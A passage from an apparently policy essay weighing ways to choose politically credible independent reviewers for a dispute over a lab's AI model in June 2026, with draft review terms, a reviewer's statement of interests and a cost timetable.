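Disclosure is the easiest option for a lab because it takes only a page of text and a few hours, and it lets readers make up their own minds. The reviewer bears most of the burden. A security specialist who lists campaign work will probably lose some readers' trust, as Nature did when it endorsed Joe Biden. Some of the best candidates may decline for that reason.

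Recusal solves the problem of a reviewer's political ties, but the review loses her expertise. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with previous ties to a lab, because so few people have the skills. Excluding everyone with a political history would shrink the pool further. It would also reward accusations, since an opponent could remove a reviewer just by calling her a partisan. Brundage and colleagues describe a compromise in which recent lab employees could do a narrow technical job on an audit that somebody else leads. Similarly, a reviewer with strong political ties could report what the model produced and leave the recommendation to others.

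A panel drawn from opposing sides makes the balance visible, but it is slower and sometimes less useful. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, of which one party can hold no more than three, and needs four votes to act, so it can deadlock along party lines. Forum AI, a company that recruits experts to judge AI models, argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that striving for "a perfectly balanced nose count" can defeat the purpose. It prefers independent thinkers who can understand the other side. The company is describing its own product, but its point is fair, because people chosen as Democrats and Republicans may feel obliged to act as such.

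Under joint selection, the lab and its critic have to agree on a reviewer, or each names one and those two name a third. Neither can easily attack a person it helped to choose. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a partial precedent. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry, and separate committees oversee its research and review the results. But either side can stall joint selection. In June 2026 the order was already in force, so delay would have hurt Anthropic far more than the government.

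Random assignment from a pool prevents the lab from picking a reviewer whose answer it can predict. It was one of the four changes behind the more honest pollution audits in Gujarat. But someone has to choose the pool, and a random draw can't correct a pool that leans one way. Kalkar and colleagues relay a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and lab staff often move in the same circles and think alike about AI risk, which could create an ideological "monoculture". A draw may also select a biology specialist for a question about software. If only six specialists are qualified and each of two sides may strike two, the draw may be between just two people.

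The last option is to let a second reviewer, whom the critics trust, see the same evidence confidentially. The public still can't see it, but hears from two reviewers with different loyalties. The lab has to show its weaknesses to someone it may regard as an opponent, and pay for much of the work twice. Companies already accept similar risks in mergers. Brundage and colleagues point out that mergers use "clean teams", who read a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions that could exploit them.

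For an urgent dispute over one flaw, the best combination looks like disclosure plus a second reviewer under seal. The first reviewer stays, so work can start at once, and critics are asked to name the second reviewer when they might otherwise only complain. Random assignment suits regular audits better because there is time to build a pool of reviewers.

### When screening becomes a loyalty test

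Any rule that takes politics into account can be used to punish people for their politics. A lab that wants to please a Republican administration could stop hiring Democrats without saying so, then reverse the policy after the next election. Specialists would notice, and some would hide their political opinions.

A government could also easily use a register of reviewers' parties to target its opponents. After what happened to Chris Krebs's colleagues, a reviewer might reasonably worry that being listed would hurt other people too.

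The information would be patchy as well. Only some American states record voters' party registration, and federal campaign reports itemise donors only once they have given more than $200, so two reviewers with the same politics can look quite different in these records. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data revealing political opinions, so a lab would need a specific legal basis to collect it from European reviewers.

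These problems are a good reason to ask reviewers about their public acts rather than their beliefs. A form could reasonably cover party offices, paid campaign work, candidacies and public endorsements from the past three years, along with public statements about the parties to the dispute. It should not cover votes, registration, family or private conversations. Reviewers should be free to decline a question, with the refusal noted. Every reviewer should get the same form, including those the government picks, because putting questions only to people whom officials dislike is a loyalty test.

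Anyone who objects to a reviewer should have to do so in writing, cite evidence, and explain how the reviewer's political link could affect this particular verdict. Calling the reviewer partisan without citing evidence would not be enough. The objector might still go to reporters, but the lab could then answer that it had a procedure for objections and that nobody had used it.

### The June 2026 appraisal under these rules

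Suppose Anthropic had prepared standard terms before it released Fable 5 on June 9, and used them when Amazon's report arrived. The terms could have been short:

1. **Question.** Does the technique give attackers anything they cannot get from other available models, and for which kinds of flaw?
2. **Evidence.** The reviewer gets Amazon's full paper, the prompts and the number of attempts, plus a working copy of the version of Fable that Amazon tested. Anthropic lists whatever it withholds and gives reasons.
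3. **Payment.** Both reviewers get the same flat fee, fixed in advance, or both work unpaid.
4. **Other reviewers.** Anthropic publishes the number of people it asked and the verdict of each one who gave an opinion.
5. **Publication.** The reviewer publishes on the fifth day, whatever the verdict. Anthropic gets twelve hours to correct facts and remove attack details, and the reviewer says whether a cut affects the conclusions.
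6. **Conduct.** Until then, the reviewer does not brief reporters or campaign on the policy.
7. **Legal protection.** Anthropic promises not to sue over good-faith work within these terms.

The sixth term would have stopped Moussouris from talking to reporters and made her choose between the open letter and the review, at least until the fifth day. She thought the order was harming defenders, so this would have been a significant restriction, and she might well have refused it.

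Her statement of interests could have drawn mostly on facts that she or reporters published anyway:

- **Payment for this review:** none.
- **Business:** founder and head of Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. Clients or investors with a stake in Anthropic, Amazon or a rival lab: for her to complete.
- **Public roles:** member of an advisory committee to the Commerce Department.
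- **Earlier positions on the question:** helped renegotiate international controls on intrusion software, and has argued that such controls hinder defenders.
- **Political offices, campaign work and public endorsements, past three years:** for her to complete, with "none" and "declined" both acceptable.

Only she could have filled in the last line, and any answer would have had drawbacks. Even "declined" would have invited speculation. But readers would at least have had her own words, next to a matching statement from the second reviewer.

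The report would have had three parts. In the first, both reviewers would have signed a description of what Fable did, including how many attempts succeeded, which flaws were already public, and whether any output was working exploit code. They would have had to describe how both defenders and attackers could use that output, or at least show readers that they disagreed.

The second part would rate the severity and state the assumptions behind the rating, as MITRE did for Dominion's voting machines. The reviewers could have called the demonstration minor and also said that nobody had checked whether the same rewording worked on harder flaws.

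Recommendations would come last, and each reviewer would sign separately. Kalkar and colleagues have a similar division in mind when they call evaluation findings "evidence, not verdicts". Moussouris could have argued for lifting the controls in her recommendations. She would also have had to make her claim that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" testable, for example by stating what rate of false alarms she would consider too high to justify blocking it.

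### A second reviewer the administration would accept

A reviewer's party would have been a poor predictor of whether the administration would accept them. Krebs was a Trump appointee, but officials were unlikely to welcome him. The simplest method would have been to ask the administration for three names and let Anthropic pick one. The rules would have barred the administration from naming a serving official or a rival lab's employee, and let Anthropic reject a name only for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of relevant skill.

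British financial regulation has a comparable arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to be reviewed by an outside "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases.

The order's licence rule for foreign nationals would have narrowed the choice of reviewer. An American with a security clearance would have been the most useful, because the White House said the specifics were classified. They could have read the secret material and published a single sentence on whether it changed the rating. But the government can revoke a clearance, so they would have risked losing it by disagreeing.

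If the administration had refused to name anyone, Anthropic could have published the offer and gone ahead with a specialist who had publicly supported export controls on AI. Officials would have found this person less persuasive than a reviewer they had named themselves, but more persuasive than a second critic of the order.

### What the steps would have cost

The times below are rough guesses that assume the work began on the morning of Friday, June 12, and that the terms already existed.

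| Step | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the terms and complete the statement of interests | Friday morning | Anthropic loses control over publication, and the reviewer makes her ties public |
| First reading of the paper | Friday | The reviewer gives up press interviews and the open letter for now |
| Choose the second reviewer | Saturday | Anthropic shows a weakness to someone its opponent trusts |
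| Repeat the tests | Sunday and Monday | Staff time, computing power and a private copy of the withdrawn model |
| Compare notes and publish | Tuesday, June 16 | Any disagreement becomes public |

Two days of testing is very little compared with earlier reviews. Charnock and colleagues note that one METR evaluator spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in March 2026. But testing Amazon's technique was a much narrower task. A computer can run a hundred attempts per model in hours, which would be enough to estimate a success rate to within about ten percentage points. A search for harder flaws would probably have taken longer, and the reviewers might have had to leave open on Tuesday whether any existed.

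Without terms prepared in advance, the schedule would have failed at the first step. Lawyers for a lab, a reviewer and possibly a government could easily spend a week negotiating secrecy and liability alone, which is partly why Charnock and colleagues recommend templates.

No version of this review would have been ready before the order arrived on the Friday. In the meantime, the obvious thing for the company to offer officials was a voluntary pause until Tuesday. That would have taken Fable offline for about five days, while the controls lasted 18 days. Counting only days offline, a pause was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an 18-day shutdown by more than 5/18, or about 28 percentage points.

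A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a pause would have averted the order. If so, pausing would have reduced the chance of a shutdown by well over 28 points. But the source spoke after the event and had an interest in blaming the company. If Anthropic's executives thought on Friday morning that the chance of a shutdown was only one in ten, no pause could have lowered it by 28 points, and refusing was reasonable given what they knew. That calculation changed once the government called with a deadline, as Anthropic says it did.

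A pause would also have set a precedent, since any official or competitor with a worrying paper could then try to get a model taken off the market for a week. A lab could limit that risk by writing conditions for a pause into its terms before release, such as requiring the complainant to hand over the evidence and name a second reviewer within a day.
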